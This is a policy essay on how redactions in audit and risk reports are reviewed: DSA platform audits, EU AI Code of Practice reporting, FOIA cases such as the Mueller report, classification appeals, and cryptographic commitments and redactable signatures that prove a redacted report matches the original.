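KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covered 23 services in the second round of audits, and 19 of them received a negative overall opinion. The shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published their audit reports by December 2025. KPMG audits some of the platforms itself, but anyone can check these counts.

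The evidence on redactions in 2025 is thinner. Writing in *DSA News*, a newsletter hostile to the law, Kogon found that X had made redactions throughout its 2025 risk assessment and hidden all the figures on reported content and enforcement. In a quick sample of other companies' reports, Kogon found redactions only in TikTok's. Neither Kogon nor Albert counted the redactions, and both looked at the platforms' own risk reports, not the audits.

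Kogon also complains about a number that X left out. In a 2024 transparency report, X disclosed that it had acted on 226,350 of 238,108 items reported by people and organisations in the EU. It had deleted 40,331 and blocked 62,802 within the EU, so Kogon inferred that it had restricted the visibility of the other 123,217. Later reports do not contain the total needed to repeat this calculation. X omitted the total rather than redacting it, so Article 42(5) would not require it to give a reason.

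### One redacted audit report

*X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, by the accounting firm BDO, is an 86-page audit of X covering August 2024 to June 2025. It lists BDO's tests and conclusion for each legal obligation. The public version often leaves out which X employees the auditors questioned and which documents they inspected.

Many of these gaps hardly matter. A reader can check whether X has a contact page for authorities by looking at the page. But BDO also tested whether X answers authorities promptly. In the public text, the auditors inspected "a", followed by a gap, and concluded that X replied in time. The missing words could describe a sample of 50 requests or a single one. X could have published the number and still kept the document's name secret.

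The EU's template for these audits calls for enough detail for an outsider to understand the findings, as 18 organisations pointed out in CDT's *Civil society statement on meaningful transparency of risk assessments*. The complete report on this test may meet that standard, but the public version does not.

The appendix for the contract between X and BDO contains only a heading and the word "[CONFIDENTIAL]". BDO reports that the contract has confidentiality clauses and that X confirmed the fee does not depend on the result. Readers cannot see whether X has any say over BDO's text, which is one of the main things they would look for. The Commission expects platforms to justify confidentiality claims for specific passages, so withholding the entire contract looks hard to defend.

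Regulators may not have complete reports either. The template calls for the name of each member of the audit team, but BDO left the names out of "this submission" for privacy reasons and offered a list on request. If the regulators received the same text, their copy lacks the names too.

BDO concluded that X had complied with Article 42(5). BDO lists three steps for Article 42(4) and (5) together. Its auditors questioned X's staff, saw that the Commission had acknowledged receiving the risk report, and checked that X had published its reports on time. BDO describes no test of X's redactions, such as comparing a public report with the complete one or examining a statement of reasons, though a reader might easily take its positive conclusion as assurance that the redactions were proper.

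The most important gap in the report is the lack of an opinion from BDO on ten provisions, including those on assessing and reducing risks to society. BDO gave none because the Commission was investigating X over these provisions and BDO lacked documents explaining the case. The 18 organisations had asked platforms to publish at least the auditors' evaluation of those risks, but no such evaluation existed for X in 2025, even in unredacted form.

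X had also changed auditors. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (DSA Observatory, 2025) describes the report by X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, as relatively critical, with negative opinions on some of the matters under investigation. This doesn't show why X switched, but it matters to regulators because even a complete report contains only the criticisms its auditor was willing to make. Some weaknesses are visible without special access. For example, BDO gave a "Positive" conclusion on the duty to explain content restrictions to users while writing that X had "partially complied".

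### Has the Commission ever objected?

In March 2025 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, that it checks whether the redactions in each public risk report stay within Article 42(5) of the Digital Services Act (DSA). There is no public sign that it has formally challenged a redaction. By August 2025 it had opened proceedings against X over ten provisions of the DSA, but not Article 42, even though X had published redacted risk reports. The first DSA fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned advertising transparency and misleading verification badges, according to Compact.

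In the November 2025 *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*, the European Ombudsman presumed that the Commission had assessed X's redactions, but noted that the Commission had not shared the assessment, so nobody could review it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission approved the redactions, objected to them in private, negotiated over them or barely looked at them.

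There is better evidence that officials read the complete reports for other purposes. The Commission received X's first risk report in September 2023 and opened a formal investigation three months later, partly because of what it found in the report. The public did not see even a redacted version for another 11 months. The Commission and national regulators then spent a year studying the first published round of reports, according to *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025).

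Officials can publish summaries of some of what they learn. In July, the European Board for Digital Services (2026), made up of the national coordinators, and the Commission published their second annual report on the most prominent and recurrent risks. But *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticised the first report for not showing clearly how its sources informed its different parts. Readers who cannot trace a finding to its source cannot tell whether it relies on text that a platform withheld.

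### What AI developers give the AI Office

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but not a full safety report.

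The safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out what AI companies report to the AI Office. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, while Meta refused. Signatories write a framework describing how they manage severe risks and, for each model, a report explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They send the AI Office the framework within five business days of confirming it, and normally send the model report by the time the model goes on the EU market. They may redact the model report only where national security law requires it.

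Signatories publish summaries of both, but only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They do not have to mark these omissions or explain them to the AI Office.

A platform under the DSA starts with its full report and blacks out passages, so readers can see where text was removed. A developer that follows the Code instead writes a separate, shorter document. In the filter example, the AI Office would read all six sentences, while the public might read only that the developer had tested its safeguards against biological misuse and judged them adequate. An official could notice that this gives a false impression, but the Code has no rule against unjustified redaction that the official could cite.

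The AI Office may not see everything an outside evaluator wrote, because signatories must attach available reports from independent evaluators only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A strict contract between a developer and an evaluator could therefore keep a finding from both the regulator and the public.

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as investigations and security interests. They may request only the data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

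They also make it harder for the AI Office to correct a misleading summary, because it may be unable to quote the passage that contradicts the summary. But Article 78 preserves the authorities' power to issue warnings, and saying only that a summary omits something important would probably reveal little confidential information. If officials delete the complete report too early, their successors won't be able to compare it with the public version when a question comes up years later.

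### Staff, reading and silence

The DSA's regulators could feasibly read all the reports. Many of the large platforms' first risk reports ran to about 90 pages, and BDO's audit report is about as long. If those lengths were typical, 23 services would produce roughly 4,000 pages a year, which one official could read in 100 working days at 40 pages a day. Judging the redactions would take longer, especially in AI reports, because the specialists needed are scarcer.

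Even a regulator with enough staff may not check whether the redactions are justified. It has the whole text, so it has less reason than any other reader to complain. Its officials will naturally spend their time on the conduct described in the report, such as a platform's failure to remove illegal content. Journalists and researchers would object much sooner, but they do not have the complete version.

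Deterrence also requires a penalty. Suppose that hiding a bad figure is worth €1 million to a platform during the weeks when the press is reading its report. If the Commission catches the redaction a year later and only asks the platform to restore the figure, the platform keeps that benefit. If the platform expects a €5 million fine when caught, hiding the figure is no longer profitable once the chance of being caught exceeds one in five. The Commission could also prevent the gain by examining proposed redactions before publication. It has the complete reports by then, but it told the Ombudsman that it checks the redactions after publication.

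Finally, the regulator may know that a public report is misleading and be unable or unwilling to say so. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it keeps the complete reports secret so that it can decide freely whether to investigate, investigate impartially, and discuss risks candidly with platforms. It added that releasing the reports early could discourage platforms from including some information.

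That last point has some merit, because a company will probably write more frankly for an official than for a newspaper. But the Commission could stay within these limits and still publish how many redactions each platform made, how many the Commission questioned, and how many the platform withdrew, much as the EPA does with chemical companies' confidentiality claims. Readers could then see whether the Commission was checking the redactions.

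### A regulator with a redacted copy

All of this assumes the regulator has the redacted text. In Illinois, officials may see an audit report only "with redactions", so they can't read the sealed annex either.

Suppose the developer in the filter report blacks out the sentence limiting the leaky feature to 30 vetted customers and calls it a trade secret. An official with the complete report can see that the favourable conclusion depends on this sentence and can ask whether the developer could publish a range instead of the exact number. An official with only the redacted copy sees no more than the public does. They can tell that the developer's explanation is thin and ask for a better one, but they cannot tell whether it is true.

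| | Platforms under the DSA | AI developers that signed the EU Code | Illinois audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator holds | Complete reports | Framework and model report, complete except for cuts that national security law requires | Redacted report |
| What the public gets | The reports with passages removed | Summaries | The report with passages removed, and a summary of the findings |
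| Must the company mark or describe removals? | Mark them, under the Commission's guidance | No | Describe each one, as far as secrecy allows |
| Who receives the reasons? | Regulators | Nobody | The public and regulators |
| Highest penalty under the law | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million |

The public in Illinois gets a reason for each redaction, which EU readers do not, but no official has the unredacted text needed to check that reason. If the attorney general sues over a redaction, a judge may be the first public official to read the redacted text.

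## Courts, information commissioners and inspectors general as reviewers of withholding

External reviewers read a full report when a developer invites them, and regulators choose which redactions to examine. A reader who doubts a particular redaction can't make either of them review it. Public records laws let that reader compel a review if a public body holds the document.

### From request to order

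Anyone requesting a record from a federal agency under the US Freedom of Information Act has to describe it reasonably but doesn't have to prove a need for it. If the agency claims an exemption and refuses, the requester can appeal to a more senior official there, and can sue if the appeal fails or the agency misses its deadline.

In court, the agency has to prove that each exemption applies, and the judge decides afresh instead of asking only whether the refusal was reasonable. The agency normally tries to prove this with a sworn declaration and a Vaughn index. If the judge is still in doubt, the judge can order the agency to hand over the full text and read it privately (in camera review). Appeals judges have said this is particularly suitable when the declarations are vague, there is evidence of bad faith, there are few documents, or the dispute turns on what the text contains. They have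 also warned trial judges not to do it routinely.

Part of the burden can move to the requester. An agency that withholds law enforcement records to protect someone's privacy must first show that release would threaten that privacy. The requester must then show that release would serve a significant public interest. A requester who alleges official misconduct needs some evidence of it, which is hard to produce when the best evidence may be in the redacted passage.

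### The Mueller report

In March 2019 Robert Mueller, the special counsel who had investigated Russian interference in the 2016 US election, gave Attorney General William Barr a 381-page report. Two days later Barr sent Congress a letter stating its principal conclusions. Mueller objected that the letter "did not fully capture" the substance of his work. Barr published a redacted version of the report on 18 April.

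The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, and the BuzzFeed journalist Jason Leopold requested the full text of the Mueller report and sued when the Justice Department missed its deadlines. The Department declared that every redaction fell within an exemption, but the trial judge would not rely on that declaration alone. Walton (2020), in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. United States Department of Justice*, wrote that he could not reconcile some of Attorney General William Barr's public statements with the public parts of the report. The exemptions the Department claimed also matched redactions it had already made on Barr's guidance, so officials might have looked for legal reasons afterwards. Walton did not have to find bad faith to look further, because it was enough that he felt "an uneasiness" and wanted to settle it before ruling.

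Readers of an AI audit report can make the same comparison. If a developer announces a reassuring result before the report comes out, and the unredacted text supports it poorly, readers have a reason to distrust the redactions as well.

Walton received the full report on 30 March 2020 and spent six months reviewing it. He sent the Department a spreadsheet of questions about particular redactions, and it answered under seal. In September he questioned the Department at a hearing that the requesters could not attend, so nobody there had a reason to challenge weak claims. But the Department filed redacted versions of its sworn answers on the public docket, so the requesters could see some of what it had told him.

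On 30 September he upheld most of the redactions. The grounds he accepted included grand jury evidence, intelligence sources, investigative techniques and personal privacy, according to the Department of Justice's summary of the ruling, *Elec. Priv. Info. Ctr. v. DOJ*. He rejected only the claims based on a privilege for advice that officials give before a decision, because Mueller had been explaining decisions he had already made. The ruling required the Department to release at least 15 pages it had blacked out, according to BuzzFeed News' *Judge Orders More Mueller Report Unredacted*.

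In his September ruling, Walton noted that the Department had already released a substantial amount of withheld text since he ordered the private reading in March. The Department would probably have released some of it anyway. For instance, it had withheld passages about Roger Stone, an associate of President Trump, to protect his right to a fair trial, and his trial was over. But an agency that knows a judge will read the withheld text has a reason to drop its weakest claims beforehand.

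Leopold and BuzzFeed appealed the redactions about people Mueller had investigated but not charged. Three appeals judges read the unredacted report. Henderson (2021), writing for the court, found that the facts in several redacted passages about possible campaign offences already appeared elsewhere in the public version. The passages mainly showed how Mueller had applied the law to those facts, and the court ordered their release. It let the Department withhold passages about people investigated for false statements and obstruction, because they contained new and damaging facts.

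Walton had read the same passages and approved all of these redactions, so even a conscientious private reading can be overruled on appeal. The appeals court's test would also work well on an AI audit report. If the report already discloses the evidence, a developer has little reason to redact the auditor's reasoning about that evidence.

After the appeal, Walton set a deadline of 25 February 2022 for the new disclosures (EPIC, 2022), more than three years after EPIC made its request in November 2018. An AI model audited at the start of such a case would probably be out of use by the end.

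### The classification appeals panel

A member of the public can seek the release of a classified document without going to court. They ask the agency to review it for declassification, appeal within the agency if it refuses, and can then go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). The panel has met since 1996, according to the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel*. Its members are senior officials from the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives and the office of the Director of National Intelligence, with a representative of the National Security Advisor. The CIA can add a voting member when the panel considers CIA information. The panel decides by majority vote, so an agency that wants to keep a document secret cannot block its release alone.

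The panel often disagrees with the agencies. The figures below come from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which provides the panel's staff; the National Archives' *Federal Panel Releases Communiqué For 2002* (2003); and a 2019 ISCAP presentation.

| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Refusal upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1996 to the late 1990s | 151 | 82 (54%) | 44 (29%) | 25 (17%) |
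| 2002 | 101 | 11 (11%) | 56 (55%) | 34 (34%) |
| Fiscal year 2018 | 145 | 55 (38%) | 57 (39%) | 33 (23%) |
| Fiscal year 2019 | 88 | 22 (25%) | 25 (28%) | 41 (47%) |

Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) counts more than 2,400 documents that ISCAP reviewed up to fiscal year 2015, with more text released from over 1,800 of them. These rates show that experienced officials, most of them from agencies with secrets of their own, regularly find that a colleague elsewhere has withheld too much. They don't show that three-quarters of all classified documents contain needless secrets, because people appeal only when they care about a document and think they might win. A reviewer can be useful without being hostile to secrecy, and it seems to be enough that the reviewer did not make the original decision and won't be blamed for reversing it.

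The panel's weakness is speed. Its backlog grew from 221 appeals in fiscal year 2010 to 1,286 in 2019, when it received 60 new appeals and decided 24. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take more than 50 years, even with no new appeals. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) reports that the panel does not take cases in the order they arrive, so appellants have little idea when they will get an answer.

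LLRX also calls for agencies to treat the panel's decisions as precedents. Otherwise, an agency that loses an appeal over one document can keep withholding the same kind of information in others. Unredacted praises the panel but acknowledges that the panel's example has had no appreciable effect on the practices of some agencies.

### Inspectors general

Inspectors general audit US government agencies from within and report to the agency's head and to Congress. They can read classified material without a lawsuit, and they can review an agency's general practices as well as single documents. The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 required the inspectors general of agencies that classify information to evaluate, twice by 2016, how well their agencies followed the rules. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2013 that auditors had found wrongly marked documents but no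 sign of widespread misclassification.

The inspectors general's findings are milder than the panel's figures, but the two don't conflict, because an official can follow every rule and still be too cautious. The inspectors general mostly asked whether officials had followed the classification rules, while the panel asks whether a particular text still needs protection.

Agencies can also redact an inspector general's own reports. In January 2015 John Roth, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, published an audit of computer security at John F. Kennedy airport in New York. The Transportation Security Administration, one of the bodies he had audited, had marked parts of it as sensitive security information. Roth asked the agency to reconsider, and it refused. He published the report with the redactions and said he feared officials had used the label to hide unflattering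 findings. He could not overrule the agency, but he could tell readers that he thought the redactions were unjustified. METR now has roughly the same right at Anthropic. Roth was in a stronger position than most AI evaluators, though, because the agency could not end his access for complaining.

### Europe's watchdogs

The European Ombudsman's case about X's first risk assessment report shows that a reviewer can win the argument without getting anything released. A journalist asked the European Commission for the report in September 2023, 12 days after X delivered it. The Commission refused in November, and refused again in June 2024 after the journalist asked it to reconsider.

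EU access law normally requires an institution to read the document and explain specifically how releasing each withheld part would cause harm. The Commission relied instead on a general presumption of secrecy, which EU courts accept for some kinds of file, such as those on mergers and state aid. An institution that can use the presumption does not have to assess the document at all, so the requester has to argue against reasons that would fit any document in the file.

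The journalist complained to the European Ombudsman, whose staff read the complete report, much as a judge would. The Ombudsman concluded that the presumption against disclosure did not apply to it. Merger law keeps outsiders from seeing the Commission's file, whereas the Digital Services Act obliges platforms to publish their risk reports, so X could not expect everything in its report to stay secret. By then X had published a redacted version, and the journalist complained that key parts were missing. In November 2025 the Ombudsman recommended that the Commission assess the report individually, including the passages X had redacted, and give reasons for anything it still withheld.

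The European Commission rejected the recommendation, arguing in its reply that releasing the report before X did would have taken away X's right to make its own redactions. If X had not answered a request for its views, officials would have had to decide which passages were sensitive. The Commission also called the wish to understand a platform's risks a private interest, and wrote that adding private interests together does not create a public one.

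The argument about timing was reasonable in June 2024 but not after X had published. The argument about sensitive passages is weaker. The Commission had told the Ombudsman that it checks platforms' redactions, and it could hardly do that without judging what is sensitive. The reply also contains the clearest public statement of that check's outcome, that the Commission "has not contested" the information X withheld.

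The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) upheld the finding of maladministration in May. It answered that a platform's services can enable identity theft, sexual violence and violations of children's rights, which are public matters. It added that if institutions could refuse access because a company might share less information in future, they could never release a document written by an outsider. But the Ombudsman's findings are not legally binding, as MLex's *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital law* (2026) notes. More than two and a half years after the request, the journalist still had only the version X had chosen to publish.

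British law gives its reviewer more power. A requester can complain to the Information Commissioner, who can demand and read the withheld text and order the public body to release it. Either side can then appeal to a tribunal. For many exemptions, the public body must show that disclosure would be likely to cause a particular harm and that the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

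A release by the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, shows what such a reviewer has to weigh. The department uses machine learning to flag claims for benefit advances that may be fraudulent. In 2024 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, used an information request to obtain the department's analysis of the system's fairness. The analysis found statistically significant disparities linked to age, disability, marital status and nationality, but redactions hid which age groups the system flagged too often and whether disabled people fared better or worse than others.

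The usual defence of such redactions is that fraudsters could use the details to avoid detection. That is a good reason to hide the features of a claim that trigger an investigation, but not to hide the direction of an age disparity, because claimants can't change their age.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

One long-running dispute over a redacted technology audit concerns Facebook. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, settled a privacy case with an order requiring an independent assessor to examine Facebook's privacy programme every two years for 20 years. The accounting firm PwC carried out the assessments. Because they went to the FTC, outsiders could request them, and the FTC released copies without the parts it considered commercially confidential.

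The redactions attracted much more attention in the spring of 2018, when the press revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook had known since December 2015 that the data had been passed on. PwC's assessment, which covered February 2015 to February 2017, concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. The public could read that conclusion, but not enough about PwC's tests to work out how PwC had reached it despite the incident. In April 2018 EPIC sued the FTC for the unredacted assessments.

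The missing text could have helped readers see how thorough PwC had been, but it could not have improved the tests. In 2019 the FTC reached a new settlement with Facebook, which paid a $5 billion penalty. The new terms, which a judge deciding whether to lift a redaction could not have ordered, require the assessor to gather and test evidence independently and not to rely primarily on assertions by Facebook's managers.

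The Supreme Court's *Argus Leader* decision, from the same year, has made requests for reports like PwC's harder to win by making confidentiality easier to prove.

### Reports that no public body holds

EPIC could sue over the Facebook assessments only because the FTC had copies. Most AI audit reports are held in full only by the developer and the auditor, both private organisations, so nobody can request them from an agency or appeal a refusal.

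Laws that do require developers to send AI records to the state often close this route as well. In Illinois, unredacted audit reports held by state officials are exempt from public records requests. California's SB 53 also exempts the incident reports and risk summaries that developers submit. Legislators want developers to be frank with officials, but these exemptions cover whole documents, so a requester has no chance to argue that one paragraph is harmless, and a judge has no reason to read the document.

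The European route looks weak too. EU access law applies to documents the Commission holds, including the safety reports that its AI Office receives under the Code of Practice. The Commission would probably claim the general presumption again. In the earlier case, the Ombudsman's best argument against that presumption was that the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the reports, but neither the AI Act nor the Code requires developers to publish full safety reports.

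### A reviewer for private reports

An equivalent reviewer for privately held reports would need a right to read the full text. The right should also cover the log of redactions and the auditor's view of each one. It could come from a statute or from a clause in the contract between developer and auditor. A statute would be stronger, because a developer could refuse to sign the clause, but readers could at least see which developers had agreed to it.

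Readers would need to be able to start a case themselves, whereas in Illinois only the attorney general can sue over a redaction. For example, a reader of the invented filter report who objects to R3, the entry on how often staff check customers' accounts, could send the reviewer a short complaint that gives the entry number and points out that the favourable conclusion depends on that entry.

The developer would then have to justify the redaction within a fixed time, in private if necessary, and would lose if it did not answer. A general claim that security procedures are confidential would not be enough. The reviewer would read the sentence, learn that staff check every day, and ask what an intruder would gain from the words "at least once a week". If the developer couldn't say, the reviewer would order it to publish those words. The exchange might take a month. The developer should also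 have a short period to appeal before publication.

A reviewer's power to give orders matters most. The Ombudsman read the full report and found against the Commission, but the finding changed nothing, whereas the Justice Department had to comply with Walton's order. A reviewer working under a contract could have similar power if both sides agreed in advance to accept its decisions, as companies do when they arbitrate a dispute.

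The classification panel is a partial model for the membership of this one. Its three or four members could include a security engineer, a biologist with experience of hazardous research, a trade secrets lawyer and a former judge. They would all need to be comfortable with keeping secrets. Unlike the classification panel, this one could not draw its members from the organisations whose redactions it reviews, because an employee of one developer would be reading a competitor's training methods.

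The reviewer would also need enough staff to avoid a backlog like the classification panel's. The earlier estimate was that five developers would produce 400 redactions a year, and the panel decided on 88 documents in fiscal year 2019. The reviewer could keep up by accepting only complaints about passages that support a report's conclusion, and by publishing a short reason for each decision. For example, once it had ruled that the frequency of staff checks can appear as a range, other developers would know what to expect, and their auditors could quote the ruling before the next report went out.

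## Cryptographic proof that a redacted report matches the original

When a reviewer orders a developer to release a redacted passage, or a developer restores the missing parts of a 2027 report in 2030, someone has to confirm that the released text is what the auditor originally wrote. Readers could ask the auditor, but by then the auditor may have lost the file, closed, or come to depend on the developer for its next contract. Cryptography can show, without relying on the auditor's records or goodwill, that nobody has altered a text since the auditor signed it, even while parts of the text stay secret.

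### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, one of the most common, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one comma gives a completely different hash. Cryptographers know of no practical way to recover an unpredictable file from its SHA-256 hash, or to make two different files with the same hash.

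An auditor can make a cryptographic commitment to a text by publishing its hash, a short value that fixes the text, while keeping the text itself private. The auditor later opens the commitment by releasing the text, and anyone can then hash it and compare the result with the published value.

A good commitment is hiding, meaning outsiders learn nothing about the text from the published value, and binding, meaning the auditor cannot produce a different text that matches that value. Binding fails if the auditor can make two files with the same hash. The auditor could then write in one report that the safeguards are adequate and in another that they are inadequate, publish the shared hash, and decide later which report to release.

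Hiding the text is easier to get wrong, because an outsider can guess it, hash the guess and see whether it matches, without reversing the hash.

### Why a short secret needs a salt

If an auditor withholds only whether a model passed a test and publishes the hash of "yes" or "no", a reader can hash both words and see which one matches.

Numbers are hardly safer. In the log for the invented filter report, entry R2 hid the number of customers who could use the leaky feature. If the auditor had published the hash of that number, and a reader assumed it was below 1,000, a laptop could hash every candidate in well under a second and find that the answer was 30. The public replacement, "fewer than 50", would cut the search to 49 numbers. A deliberately slow hash function wouldn't help much, because even at one second per guess, 1,000 guesses would take only 17 minutes.

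The remedy is a salt, a long random number that the auditor joins to the text before hashing. The commitment is then

C = H(r ‖ m)

where H is the hash function, r is the salt, m is the text and ‖ means joining one to the other. With a 128-bit salt, there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible salts for each candidate text. Someone who tried a trillion combinations a second would need about ten billion billion years to get through them. To open the commitment, the auditor publishes both r and m.

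The salt has to stay secret until then, and every passage needs its own. If the auditor used one salt for the whole report, opening R1 would reveal it, and readers could then find R2 in at most 49 guesses. The auditor must also keep the salts, because nobody can open a commitment without them. A law that requires a developer to keep the unredacted version should therefore cover the salts too.

### An eight-passage report

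The auditor could publish one salted hash for each passage, or combine them all into a single value using a Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in the late 1970s. Suppose the full filter report has eight passages, and the developer wants to withhold passage 3, which describes the leaky feature, and passage 6, which covers how often staff check customers' accounts.

The auditor first hashes each of the eight passages with its own salt, so that h1 = H(r1 ‖ m1) for passage m1 and salt r1. The auditor then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so that h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2), and repeats this until one value, the root, is left.

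```
                        root
                 /                \
            h1234                  h5678
           /     \                /     \
        h12       h34          h56       h78
       /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
      h1   h2  [h3]  h4      h5  [h6]  h7   h8
```

The auditor signs the root, together with the report's title, its date and the number of passages. The auditor makes this digital signature with a private key that no one else holds, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The auditor should post that public key somewhere the developer doesn't control.

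The public version then contains

- the text and salts of passages 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8
- the hashes h3 and h6 in place of the missing passages
- the root and the auditor's signature

A reader's software hashes the six visible passages with their salts, uses h3 and h6 for the two missing passages, and computes the seven hashes above them. If the result equals the root and the signature is valid, the six passages are unchanged from the report the auditor signed and in their original order, and two others are missing.

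If passage 4 says the developer "had not closed" the gap and the developer changes this to "is addressing", h4 changes, so the result no longer matches the root and the check fails. The check also fails if the developer deletes passage 3 and leaves no hash in its place. Because every hash has the same length, h3 doesn't reveal how long passage 3 was, whereas a black box might.

Once the developer has fixed the feature, the auditor can release passage 3 and its salt. A reader who kept the redacted report only has to check that they produce h3. A judge who has only the signed root, and none of the other passages, needs three more hashes, h4, h12 and h5678. The judge's software then computes

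1. H(r3 ‖ m3) = h3
2. H(h3 ‖ h4) = h34
3. H(h12 ‖ h34) = h1234
4. H(h1234 ‖ h5678) = root

The judge needs one extra hash for each level of the tree, so a report with eight passages requires three and one with 1,024 passages requires ten. None of these hashes reveals the passages beneath it, so the auditor can prove what one passage said without showing the judge the rest.

The auditor decides where each passage begins and ends, and the developer can remove only whole passages. If each page is one passage, the developer has to remove a whole page to hide one number. It is better to make each sentence a passage and to give sensitive numbers and names passages of their own.

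### Who may remove what

An ordinary digital signature covers a whole file and becomes invalid if anyone removes a word. Cryptographers have designed several kinds of signature that remain valid after permitted changes. These differ in who may make the changes and whether readers can see them.

In 2001, Ron Steinfeld, Laurence Bull and Yuliang Zheng proposed content extraction signatures. These let someone who holds a signed document share selected parts of it with a valid signature, without going back to the signer. The signer can set rules about which parts may be removed. For example, an auditor could allow the developer to remove the name of the leaky feature but not the sentence restricting it to vetted customers.

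Robert Johnson, David Molnar, Dawn Song and David Wagner coined the term "redactable signatures" in 2002. Their scheme uses a hash tree like the one above, and anyone who holds the document can remove passages from it. They also generated the salts from a tree, which reduces how much the developer has to publish. In the eight-passage report, four values would replace the six salts, because one value would cover passages 1 and 2 and another 7 and 8.

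A redactable signature would help in Illinois, where the lead auditor certifies the full report but the developer publishes the redacted copy. Readers could confirm that every remaining sentence was the auditor's own and count the missing ones. But anyone could redact the published copy further. A hostile blogger could replace the favourable conclusion with its hash, and the signature would still be valid. Readers would see the extra gap, though, and could compare the copy with the one on the developer's website.

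Giuseppe Ateniese and co-authors proposed sanitizable signatures in 2005. The signer marks certain passages and names a person who may rewrite them, and the signature stays valid whatever that person writes there. In their scheme, readers cannot tell whether the marked text is the original or a replacement, although the signer can prove which it is in a dispute. This suits a hospital that wants to replace patients' names with codes. In an audit report, it would let a developer change "failed" to "passed" under the auditor's signature, so an auditor should not use it for findings.

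Selective-disclosure credentials, such as mobile driving licences and SD-JWT tokens, are the most widely deployed relatives of these signatures. The issuer salts and hashes each field, such as name or date of birth, and signs the list of hashes. The holder can then prove to a bar that they are over 18 by revealing one field and its salt. SD-JWT also lets issuers add decoy hashes to hide how many fields the holder has withheld. An audit report should not include decoys, because readers need to count the removals.

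| | Who may remove text | Can anyone reword what remains? | Do readers see the gaps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signature | Nobody | No | There are none |
| Content extraction signature (2001) | Anyone with the signed text, within the signer's rules | No | Yes |
| Redactable signature (2002) | Anyone with the signed text | No | Yes |
| Sanitizable signature (2005) | A named person, who replaces text in marked passages | Yes, in marked passages | No, replacements look like originals |
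| Selective-disclosure credential | The holder, for fields the issuer allows | No | Yes, but decoys can hide the number |

Credentials are easier to redact than reports. Readers know a driving licence includes a date of birth, and hiding it doesn't change the meaning of the name. Sentences in an audit report depend on one another, so a reader who sees six of eight passages can be misled even if all six are authentic.

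### Anthropic's sealed vulnerabilities

AI developers and auditors do not appear to have used redactable signatures in a published report, but Anthropic has used plain commitments on a large scale for software flaws its models found.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Maintainers of the affected software had fully fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws it had found, so publishing the evidence would have helped attackers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead published 15 SHA-3 hashes of reports and working exploits in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Two were for attacks on web browsers and one was for bypassing a phone's lock screen. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

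They also said that a commitment proves nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty". They attributed the commitments' hiding and binding properties mainly to the difficulty of finding a text that matches a given hash. Binding also requires that no one can feasibly prepare two texts with the same hash in advance, and cryptographers know of no practical way to do that with SHA-3 either.

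The post's appendix gives the 15 values only as hashes, with no note that Anthropic has opened any of them. If Anthropic had reported every flaw by the day of the post, the last deadline would have been 20 August 2026. The post doesn't give the reporting dates, so readers cannot tell whether any of the 15 is overdue.

Anthropic has opened other commitments. In May it launched a public ledger of hashes, which listed 7,349 by 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Each entry shows more detail as the finding moves towards publication.

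| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The hash and the date of the commitment |
| After Anthropic sends the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the finding's identifier, the project, the type of flaw and, normally, the full committed record |

The findings public by November included a critical flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts a large share of internet traffic. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check a published finding. The reader downloads the committed record, computes its SHA-3-512 hash and compares it with the hash in the ledger. The record describes the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings at the time. If the outside security firm later changes its rating, Anthropic shows the new rating next to the sealed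 one.

The record contains only a hash of the exploit code, so Anthropic can reveal the record while keeping the exploit secret. Anthropic's list of the record's contents does not mention a random salt. A salt matters little when the record includes a long technical description, because nobody could guess that word for word, but it would matter a great deal for a record with little more than a project's name and a severity rating.

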